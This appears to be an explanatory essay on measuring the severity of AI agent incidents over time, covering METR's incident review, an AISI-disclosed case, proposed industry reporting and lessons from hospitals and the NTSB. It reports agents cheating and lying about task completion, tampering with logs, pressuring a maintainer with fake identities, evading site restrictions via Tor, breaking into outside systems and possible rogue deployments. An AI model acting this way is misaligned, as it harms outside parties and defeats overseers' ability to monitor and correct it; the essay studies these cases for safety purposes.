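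The 44 incidents are not a random sample. METR took 18 from its own evaluations. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share mostly reflects how much it publishes, and a company that disclosed nothing would have had no incidents in the public portion.

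In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and acted deceptively, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, though it could not rule out that companies had missed or withheld much worse incidents.

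*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by July, agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with logs to help get their cheating past the scorer. This may be an escalation, but METR's earlier finding was about *effective* steps to erase evidence, so a failed attempt would not have contradicted it. Comparing the two periods requires first deciding whether to count attempts.

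### Rating one incident

In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident in enough detail for outsiders to rate its severity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents with internet access working on a hacking challenge. One of them, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also used Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic, to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. A maintainer rejected the code.

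On METR's overreach scale, this incident would probably count as subverting routine security. The agent targeted strangers and evaded a website's restrictions, but it did not try to break out of its sandbox or resist shutdown. Its deception should rank higher within the same range. A rater could argue for the top tier because the agent altered evidence while a human was questioning it. However, the maintainer was reviewing a code change, not investigating a rogue agent, and AISI could still reconstruct what had happened.

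The overreach rating also depends on what the agent believed. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test. METR's scale covers what an agent did *knowingly*, so an agent that believed the maintainer was part of the exercise should score lower. Two careful raters who agree on the facts could therefore give ratings a whole tier apart.

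Coarser scales avoid some of these arguments but can hide a trend. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, uses warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental loss of control). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the Hugging Face break-in, the AISI episode and a set of intrusions by Anthropic's models all at Level 2, although IST considered the AISI episode the most concerning of the three. Incidents could get worse for some time before one reached Level 3.

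### What a severity series would need

A developer can check whether reviewers are growing more lenient by having them rate old cases again, mixed in with new ones and without dates or model names. Suppose reviewers originally rated 15 of 20 old cases as severe, but a year later rate only nine of the same 20 that way. Because the cases are the same, the reviewers' standard must have changed. Analysts can then correct or discard the new ratings. The old cases should be obscure, because any reviewer would recognize a well-known one such as the Hugging Face break-in.

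Raters can agree fairly well when scoring AI misbehavior. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) had two experts score 52 social media posts for signs that an AI system was covertly pursuing goals of its own. The experts' agreement was 0.70, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement was 0.77 with the experts' consensus and 0.98 with its own earlier scores.

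A language model is an attractive rater of severity because a version that is kept unchanged will not get used to anomalies from one year to the next. The developer would have to keep that version running after newer ones replaced it, and should choose a model whose own behavior is not among the cases it rates.

A series also needs a denominator, such as *agent-hours*, where one agent working for one hour counts as one. The following numbers are invented.

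| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 5 million |
| Incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 20 | 12 |
| Severe incidents | 2 | 15 |
| Severe incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 3 |

Suppose an organization's AI incidents have tripled, but the rate per agent-hour has fallen by 40%, while the rate of severe incidents per agent-hour has risen by half. A manager could truthfully report any one of these three figures, and would be tempted to choose the 40% fall. The number of severe incidents has also risen from 2 to 15, which matters to the people they might harm, regardless of how many hours the agents worked.

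Incident rates are comparable only if their denominators count similar runs. IST reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's models got it through a configuration error in a partner's test environment. Most of Anthropic's runs probably offered no chance to attack anyone outside, so a fair comparison would include only the runs that did.

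Even the numerator is debatable, because anomalies can be counted in different units. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in those 10 runs. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists them all as one incident, number 1633. Any of these units would work if the people keeping the series always used the same one.

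### Why AI is harder to score than a reactor

AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of the accident models behind the NRC's precursor scores. In the AISI case, one of the last barriers was a maintainer's judgment. The project was fairly safe if maintainers approve such code once in 100 attempts, but the same event was 20 times as dangerous if they approve it once in five. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, but it had no failure rate from which to calculate the risk.

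METR's tiers are a reasonable substitute because they rank incidents by the oversight needed to stop them. But unlike probabilities, ranks cannot be added or averaged. Suppose one quarter has ten incidents in tier 2, and the next has nine in tier 1 and one in tier 4. If the tiers count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, average severity falls from 2 to 1.3. If they count as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, it rises from 10 to about 101. The tier definitions give no reason to prefer either set of numbers, so a developer should publish the rate at each tier and leave out the average.

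Reactors also run for decades, while developers replace their models every few months. Suppose a model works for 2 million agent-hours without a severe incident. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as

3 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1.5 per million agent-hours

and by then its successor may have arrived, with no record at all. Running old and new models on the same test helps. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for the model before it and 10% for the one before that. Those figures have a denominator and a fixed task, and they show a change that a list of incidents could easily miss.

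They also apply to only one task, and results depend heavily on the task. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. If developers give each new model harder work, cheating may rise even if the tendency to cheat at a given difficulty stays the same. AISI ran into a version of this problem when mistakes in some of its prompts led agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution.

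Better monitoring can make incidents seem more frequent when behavior hasn't changed. If a developer replaces a monitor that catches 20% of incidents with one that catches 60%, recorded incidents triple even if behavior stays the same. The developer can measure the difference by running both monitors on the same logs for a month. If the old one finds 10 incidents and the new one finds 25, analysts can multiply the earlier counts by 2.5, although this fails for any kind of incident the old monitor could not detect. Running the new monitor over the old logs is better, if the developer has kept them. Planting known examples of misbehavior, which 80,000 Hours describes as a way to check whether a monitor can be trusted, would show how much the new monitor still misses.

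Models may also suspect they are being tested, which can distort the results in either direction. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than usual. But in one of the intrusions that Anthropic found and IST described, Claude recognized that its plan would be a real attack on the real internet, then wrongly decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. A rise in severity could therefore mean that models have become more reckless, or only that more of them think their actions in a test don't matter. Raters need the model's written reasoning to distinguish these explanations, and even that may not be enough.

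### What the existing records measure

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news reports, is mainly useful for counting incidents. RockCyber, citing the AI Index, puts its totals at 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The 55% increase could come from worse behavior, wider use of AI or more reporters covering it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that news coverage favors events that are novel, emotive or deadly. This is a serious defect in a record meant to counter habituation, because journalists can become habituated too. Once sandbox escapes by agents stop being news, fewer cases will reach the database, and the count may fall while the problem grows.

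The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates AI "incidents", which led to harm, from "hazards", which plausibly could. An AI system assigns the labels, and they are not always convincing. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* reports that break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents "led to cybersecurity breaches", but classes them as a hazard because no actual harm is described. The entry shows no severity score. According to OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, the OECD's common reporting framework may become the basis of an international standard, but it still lacks information that security teams need.

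Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected posts from X in which users shared screenshots or transcripts of AI misbehavior, and had Opus 4.6 score them all from 0 to 9 under the same instructions. Incidents that scored at least 5 rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month, beginning in October 2025, to 319 in the last, which ended in March 2026. The wider pool of posts about such behavior grew only 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone does not explain the rise. Greater use of agents might, because if people ran five times as many agents by March, the rate of incidents per agent would not have risen.

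Their score is also a poor measure of severity. An incident can get a 5 because the behavior was minor or because the evidence was weak, and the researchers intended the scores for deciding what to investigate first. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent published a blog post shaming the volunteer who had rejected its code for a software project.

OpenAI has published the number of sessions it monitored along with its severity levels, which is rarer than publishing the levels alone. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the highest level. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not reported.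 If OpenAI published these figures monthly, they would start a time series. That series would still have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not run its monitors on the tests in which that happened.

| Record | How it grades severity | Consistent over time? | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Two scales of four tiers | One collection so far | None |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 0 to 9, mixed with strength of evidence | Yes, over five months | Posts |
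| OpenAI's coding monitor | Severity levels | One total for five months | Coding sessions |
| System card comparisons | Rate of one behavior only | Yes, if the test stays the same | Attempts |
| IST | Levels 0 to 5 | Three cases | None |
| OECD monitor | Incident or hazard | Doubtful | None |
| AI Incident Database | Yearly totals only count | Depends on news coverage | None |

METR has the best severity scale, and it planned to repeat its study later in 2026 with any company willing to take part. If it blindly re-rated the original 44 incidents alongside the new ones, it could produce the first two points of a time series. It would also need the companies to disclose how much work their agents did.

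Raters also need more information about incidents. METR found some public incidents hard to grade because companies had disclosed so little about them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of information an investigator needs, which are logs of the agent's activity, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools the agent used. Public databases usually lack the most revealing information, such as a model's written reasoning, because companies share information voluntarily and much of it is sensitive. Without the reasoning, a rater can see that an agent crossed a boundary but often cannot tell whether it did so by mistake.

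### The industry's proposal

On August 4, 2026, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE as a confidential exchange modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system. Contributors included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. Members would report when an AI system entered an outside system without authorization, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected something was wrong. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that members would also report certain near misses.

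A member would have four business days to send SAFE a first confidential report, 30 days to publish a preliminary account where appropriate, and 90 days to provide an update on repairs. Cybersecurity Dive notes a separate 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Members would also have to keep the agent's prompts, actions, permissions and credentials. This requirement may be the most useful for tracking severity, since nobody can re-rate an old case without its logs.

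Under the draft, an agent's belief that it was in a simulation "may explain an incident, but it does not remove the duty to report it." That is the right rule for reporting, even though METR's scale takes the agent's knowledge into account, because a rater can lower the score for a misunderstanding only if somebody has reported the incident.

The rule on near misses will matter most for spotting a trend. In June, OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal software store but had not yet broken into another company, so the June 27 alert might have reached SAFE only as a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven design choices, including how far a risk must have materialized before anyone reports it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses and other precursors better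 than formal reporting does. Voluntary sharing may bring in more candid accounts, but the number of reports would then be as hard to interpret as in aviation.

SAFE would offer companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose, whereas the FAA waives some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies were then commenting on a draft and were not yet submitting embarrassing incidents. Neither the Linux Foundation's announcement nor Axios' account mentions a severity scale or a count of agent-hours. SAFE could add both without breaching confidentiality by publishing the number of incidents at each severity level alongside its members' combined agent-hours.

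## Does treating small failures as warnings make organizations safer?

A severity record helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the June 27 alert, found its cause and let the test continue. *High-reliability organizations* run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. Researchers who study them think they avoid mistakes like OpenAI's partly through *preoccupation with failure*, the practice of treating small failures as signs of a larger fault.

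Treating small failures as warnings probably makes organizations safer, but the evidence for the practice is weaker than its reputation suggests. Hospital units whose nurses treat small failures this way report fewer errors. But when American veterans' hospitals adopted a high-reliability program, the first 18 to do so did no better than the rest on deaths and permanent injuries.

### From flight decks to five principles

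After the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies were so complicated that serious accidents were bound to happen. Partly in response, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed to prove otherwise, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants. They found that on a carrier, at least three people shared control over the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing.

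In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this research into five principles. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) turned a later version of those principles into nine survey questions for hospital nurses.

| Principle | What it means | What nurses on such a unit do |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Look for trouble before it appears | Tell the next shift what to watch for |
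| Reluctance to simplify | Question the obvious explanation | Discuss other ways to do routine work |
| Sensitivity to operations | Know what is happening now, and who is doing it | Know one another's skills |
| Commitment to resilience | Catch errors and recover before they get worse | Talk about mistakes and how to prevent them |
| Deference to expertise | In a crisis, let whoever knows most decide | Pool their knowledge when a patient is in danger |

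*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes the fifth principle of the 1999 version, which was looser. Anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly goes to the whole organization instead of up a fixed reporting path, in the hope that it reaches someone who understands it. Sharing news this widely could have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when the leaders handling the Artifactory outage did not know about the message board that some of their colleagues had already seen.

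### What the practice asks of people

An organization preoccupied with failure encourages staff to report every mistake and studies the small ones closely. It assumes that its systems can fail in ways nobody has seen yet. A pilot program at the Truman veterans' hospital in Missouri put this attitude into practice through regular activities. According to *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), leaders walked the wards daily and staff held a safety forum every month. Each year the hospital surveyed its safety culture and trained people to trace errors to their causes.

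Such organizations also distrust long quiet periods. Suppose a team usually files ten anomaly reports a month. If nothing has changed, a month with two or fewer would happen by chance only about once in 30 years. A manager who sees two reports should find out whether the work has become safer or people have stopped reporting.

Anyone can safely be given the authority to stop work if stopping is itself safe, but it isn't always. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing but may not order one. The sky around a carrier is usually fairly empty, so aborting a landing is almost always safe, and the sailor can decide without a wider view of the situation. At a busy airport, however, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from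 a crossing runway.

### The evidence from hospitals

Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units at 13 hospitals, then counted the medication errors and patient falls reported over the next six months in the 94 units that supplied figures. Each extra point on their seven-point scale was associated with 49% fewer reported errors and 47% fewer falls. But few units were a whole point apart. The standard deviation between units was only 0.35 points in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (2007), which analyzes 78 units from the same survey. A difference of that size would correspond to about 21% fewer errors and 20% fewer falls.

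These are correlations, and they depend on what nurses chose to report. Earlier research had found that reporting systems caught only 5% to 15% of medication errors, so a unit could triple its recorded errors by reporting more of them. Vogus and Sutcliffe answer that nurse managers also gave lower safety ratings to units with many reports. That is some evidence that the reports reflect actual safety, but the managers had probably seen them. In the same analysis, each extra point of trust in the manager was associated with 22% more reported errors, as one would expect if trust made people more willing to report them. If preoccupation with failure also encourages reporting, the survey may have understated its benefit.

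The second analysis linked the high-reliability habits to fewer errors mainly where nurses trusted their manager or where most patients were on a standard treatment plan. Staff may discuss mistakes only superficially if they expect to suffer for admitting them.

Later studies tested whole programs. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) found 11 qualifying studies published since 2016. Four measured serious harm, including *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) and *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024).

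| Study | Design | Result for serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital network, 2012–2015 | 32 hospitals, before and after | 32% fewer serious safety events |
| Truman, 2016–2018 | One hospital, before and after | No significant change |
| Randall and colleagues | 25 children's hospitals, compared at one time | No link with overall high-reliability score |
| Sawyer and colleagues | 18 early adopters and 121 other hospitals, before and after | No significant difference |

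The children's hospitals had the most impressive result, with serious safety events falling from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. But the study had no comparison group. The network also required its members to follow "care bundles", sets of proven steps for preventing particular infections and injuries, and these may explain much of the drop.

Randall and colleagues did find less harm at hospitals with a better safety culture, which was one of three components of their score. But this was the only significant result of four tests, so it may be due to chance. Their sample was also small, and most hospitals in the wider survey had recently had a merger, a change of leadership or another upheaval that could have hidden a benefit.

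At Truman, reports of minor events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, while near misses that could have caused severe harm fell from 104 to 42. Better reporting should mostly add minor events, so this is the pattern to hope for. But the result comes from one hospital, and the number of patients seriously harmed did not change significantly.

In the best comparison, by Sawyer and colleagues, the 18 hospitals that began the program in 2019 reported more events and more close calls. Events causing lesser harm rose slightly at these hospitals and fell at the comparison hospitals, perhaps because staff at the early sites reported more of them. Serious harm did not differ between the groups, but this does not show that the program failed, because such events are rare and all 121 comparison hospitals soon started the same program, 54 in 2020 and 67 in 2021.

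Hospitals have shown that they can get staff to report more, but the evidence that this makes patients safer is weaker. Hospitals also find the effort hard to sustain. In 2013, Chassin and Loeb wrote in *High-Reliability Health Care* that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout.

### Chosen because they had done well

The Berkeley researchers studied organizations with good safety records and looked for what they had in common. Leveson and colleagues object that this method cannot show which practices caused the good records. If 80% of organizations doing hazardous work held daily risk briefings, about 80% of the safe ones would hold them even if briefings were useless. To tell whether the briefings helped, a researcher would have to study organizations with bad records too.

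A good record may also be luck. An organization with a 2% chance of disaster each year has a 36% chance of getting through 50 years without one.

The researchers also studied parts of institutions rather than whole ones. *Organizing for Reliability*, a retrospective on the work, reports that it began with three complex subunits. A well-run flight deck is weak evidence about the rest of a navy, or even about the same crew on another day. In 2001 the submarine Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing boat after crew members failed to question the commanding officer, even though their jobs required it. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of an anesthesia safety foundation, the submarine's culture of reliability broke down within hours.

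### Perrow, Sagan and the limits of vigilance

Perrow thought vigilance could not prevent every accident. In a system with *interactive complexity*, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the system also has *tight coupling*, each part affects the next so quickly that operators have no time to work out what is happening. Adding backups makes this worse by creating more possible interactions and encouraging people to take risks. The blog essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict on Three Mile Island: "the system caused the accident, not the operators."

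Perrow also saw a dilemma in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot to make decisions while tight coupling requires central control. One reply, in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), is that high-reliability organizations can safely leave individual decisions to people on the spot because they centralize their goals and culture.

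Leveson and colleagues' more damaging reply is that Perrow's categories predict accidents badly. Perrow rated aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airlines have very few accidents. Mining is dangerous despite its fairly low ratings. Perrow conceded that he might have based some of the ratings on a rough idea of how often each industry had accidents. Engineers can also choose looser coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake.

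The political scientist Scott Sagan concludes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that backups, discipline and experience, which are supposed to make an organization reliable, had not made the American nuclear arsenal safe. In November 1979 the North American air defense command mistook an exercise tape for a real attack. Seven months later a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, repeats Sagan's explanation for why organizations learn so little from such episodes: "denial of responsibility, faulty reporting, and reconstruction of history."

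This is a serious objection to preoccupation with failure, since people can learn from a near miss only if they hear an honest account of it. The usual reply is that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues note that the same near misses could be evidence either that the military was lucky or that its defenses worked well. Sagan thought those who call the arsenal safe should have to prove it without relying on what Borrie quotes as "a perfect safety record that never really existed." That seems right, though Sagan's cases mostly show that organizations find honest learning difficult, especially under secrecy, and not that it fails when they manage it.

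For AI developers, the most important objection is that the celebrated organizations had unusually easy conditions. They understood the technical side of their work almost completely, and their technology changed slowly. Aircraft carriers, for example, went through only a few major changes in about 75 years. Researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Safety was also a large part of these organizations' purpose, whereas a chemical company's purpose is to make chemicals.

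The Berkeley group would dispute some of this. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) called flight operations at sea the least stable environment they had studied, and the one with the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. Both descriptions can be true, because conditions on deck change by the minute but the crew works with equipment whose failures the navy has known for decades.

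Looking for failures can also miss accidents in which no part fails. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed even though every part worked as specified. Its legs sent stray signals as they unfolded during the descent, and the software treated these as a sign of landing and shut off the engines. Similarly, an AI agent that completes its task by using a password it should not have had may look like a success, so developers need to investigate surprising successes as well as failures.

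### What carries over to AI laboratories

Dietterich argued that wherever an AI error could be catastrophic, the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organization, and that nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible. For example, face recognition used by the South Wales police at 15 public events caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of the alarms were wrong. Police at an event may have time to check every alarm, but an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed does not.

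Dietterich was writing mainly about organizations that use AI, but developers face the same difficulty with their own alerts. High-reliability organizations try to study every known failure, but no staff could do that by hand for tens of thousands of incidents. A developer could use software to sort the incidents and send reviewers all the unfamiliar ones plus a random sample of the routine ones. If 1% of the incidents filed as routine were actually serious, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. NASA had no comparable check on foam strikes once it classified them as "in-family".

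Reliance on expertise transfers badly from aircraft carriers to AI, because a carrier crew can learn from decades of landings, while nobody has that kind of experience with a model that finished training last month. The suspicion that a system may fail in some new way should transfer better, since it doesn't depend on knowing the system well.

Stopping should transfer best to AI. Pausing a test, like aborting a landing, takes time and money but rarely endangers anyone. If OpenAI's responders had stopped the ExploitGym run on June 27, the company would have lost some computing time. A developer could let any employee stop a test or training run, but require a named official to approve the restart. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on is more like aborting a landing at a busy airport, so the decision needs someone who can see the wider consequences.

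Dietterich went further and proposed that AI systems watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency and have the power to halt operations. This would address habituation directly. It looks riskier now that models tamper with logs and deceive their users, but a monitor that could only stop work could do only limited harm.

Competition is harder to deal with. Before the Columbia accident, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline, while managers kept saying that safety came first. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on disasters to AI, warns against treating safety culture as something a company can add on. A worker's decision to stop work will hold only if the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

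Others have tried to turn the culture into something outsiders can check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) translates preoccupation with failure into required documentation, adversarial testing and several layers of safety checks. Barkett and colleagues doubt that such requirements are enough, because an organization can complete every safety process and still have a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors also judge whether a company has a culture of actively looking for hidden faults. Auditors can verify documents much more easily than attitudes, but in the hospitals Randall and colleagues studied, culture was associated with less harm, while formal process improvement was not.

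### What developers have put in place

AI developers have adopted some of these practices. Anthropic, for example, reviewed its past evaluation runs rather than assuming that a lack of reported problems meant there were none. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy also promised staff an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation. That promise covers rule-breaking, but an organization that has become used to anomalies also needs people to report odd behavior that breaks no rule.

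OpenAI can estimate how much misbehavior by its coding agents its staff miss or leave unreported by comparing their reports with what its monitor catches. Hospitals find this kind of estimate very difficult to make. OpenAI's new default of pausing after the most severe alerts is a form of stop-work authority, but it is narrower than the authority on an aircraft carrier because an alert triggers the pause, rather than any worried employee.

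Written rules do not show whether people feel free to use them. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing how often staff stop a run and how many of those stops turn out to be unnecessary. The number of unnecessary stops should not be close to zero. If a break-in would do 100 times as much harm as stopping a run, staff should stop whenever they think the chance of a break-in is above 1%, and most of their stops may then prove unnecessary. Managers would have to keep thanking staff for these stops and make sure that colleagues who had sat through 50 false alarms still took the next alarm seriously.

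## Do independent accident boards break habituation?

The people who review a danger are often the ones who have grown used to it. An *accident board* gives the review to people independent of both the operator and the regulator. It investigates accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame.

Accident boards are very good at exposing habituation, but they usually investigate only after a disaster, and they can't make anyone act on their findings. The best-known board, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, gets most of its recommendations carried out, although some have taken decades.

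### How the NTSB works

The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, so an embarrassed airline or agency can't persuade it not to. It has more trouble keeping up with its duties on railroads and pipelines. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* has about 20 pages listing accidents whose investigations it did not complete, most of them on railroads.

Investigators go to the site, recover the wreckage and recorders, and can subpoena documents and witnesses. Under the *party system*, the board invites organizations with technical knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to help collect facts. The FAA takes part in every aviation case, but lawyers and insurers cannot. The parties can propose findings, but the board's own staff write the analysis. This gives a small agency help from people who know the machines, but some of them work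 for companies that may soon face lawsuits. RAND warned in 1999 that the risk of lawsuits gave the parties reasons to protect themselves.

Congress created the board in 1967 as an independent agency within the Department of Transportation, then moved it out in 1974. Congress reasoned that no agency could do this work unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. If the board were part of the department, the department would be judging itself if an accident revealed failings in its own rules or inspections. The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them to five-year terms.

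The board writes no safety rules and fines nobody, and courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for people to talk to investigators. But the board is not entirely separate from blame, because it also hears appeals from pilots whose licenses the FAA has suspended, and its findings can criticize individuals harshly.

At the end of a major investigation, NTSB members debate the draft report in public, then vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. Because of the law on open meetings, this debate is the first time the members and their staff discuss the draft together, as Homendy explained in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision over the Potomac* (2026). The board can only try to persuade others to follow its recommendations. When it sent its recommendations on the Washington collision to the FAA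 and the Army, the NTSB (2026) wrote that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days." It judges each reply and keeps a recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up.

### What outsiders saw in Washington

The board's investigation of the January 2025 collision ended a year later with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. One finding describes something very close to habituation. The Army instructor admitted to a habit of answering traffic warnings before seeing the other aircraft, which was against FAA rules. But handing responsibility to helicopter pilots early kept heavy traffic moving through a small space, and controllers came to assume that any pilot who asked for that responsibility had seen the right airplane.

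Homendy (2026) gave the Senate the board's full analysis in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The analysis applies Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to this practice, and the board concluded that it had drifted, making a collision more likely. The tower's operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work."

The FAA already had most of the clues:

- In November 2024, FAA auditors noticed a controller telling landing pilots that nearby helicopters had them in sight, before the helicopter crews had reported seeing anything.
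- An automated system flagged 874 risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls.
- Until 2023, supervisors had to log the time and reason whenever they gave one controller both the airplane and the helicopter traffic. The tower then dropped this rule. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both, although enough staff were present to split the work.
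- Controllers asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, on the grounds that hotspots concern traffic on the ground.

Each of these decisions probably looked minor at the time. The board could see the pattern partly because it compared the tower's practice with the written rules, while people at the tower compared each shift with the last one. It also combined records that no single organization had. Most helicopter operators, for example, did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

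The board also had the benefit of hindsight. Once two aircraft have collided at a spot, the old warnings about it are easy to pick out, but a reviewer in 2024 would have had to find them among warnings about many other places. The board had argued for years that pilots could not reliably avoid each other by eyesight, but it investigated this route only after the crash.

Even with subpoena power, the board struggled to get evidence. The FAA repeatedly failed to supply information, sometimes after agreeing to. One air traffic safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. At the public hearing, the board seated FAA managers away from their subordinates because it worried that the managers were influencing the subordinates' answers.

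### How much of its advice people take

The board has issued more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967. Recipients implemented 82% of the 13,000 or so that it has closed. That is an impressive figure for a body that can't give orders, but it excludes every recommendation that is still open. Suppose recipients had implemented 41 of a board's 100 recommendations, rejected nine and were still resisting or considering the other 50. The board could truthfully report an implementation rate of 82%, although fewer than half its recommendations had taken effect.

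The NTSB's open recommendations include some of its hardest cases. At the end of 2025, the board considered the responses to 197 open recommendations to the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation's agencies unacceptable, including 60 to the FAA. Across all recipients, the board closed 113 recommendations that year as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. For the FAA alone, it closed nine as acceptable and six as unacceptable.

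The 82% adoption rate is also an imperfect measure of influence. Some recipients would have made the change anyway, and the board may choose recommendations that it expects them to accept. But the rate leaves out 356 improvements that the NTSB counted in 2025, which organizations made without a formal recommendation.

How quickly a recommendation is adopted depends heavily on what the board asks for. In March 2025, 37 days after the Washington collision, it urged the FAA to keep helicopters off part of the route while airplanes were using the runway it crossed. That change needed only an order from officials who already controlled the route, and the secretary of transportation acted at once.

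Equipment takes much longer. In 1969 an airliner and a small plane collided in Indiana, killing 83 people, and the board soon called for collision-avoidance systems in all civil aircraft. Homendy told the Senate that the FAA required such systems in airliners only after two more decades and an act of Congress. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, the board made 25 recommendations to the FAA. The board eventually closed ten of them because it judged the FAA's response unacceptable.

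### The dispute over ADS-B In

The most contested recommendation after the Washington collision is that the FAA require ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them. It works by receiving position broadcasts from ADS-B Out, which aircraft in busy airspace must already carry. The board has recommended requiring ADS-B In 17 times since 2006, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied to one of these recommendations that the existing rules were adequate.

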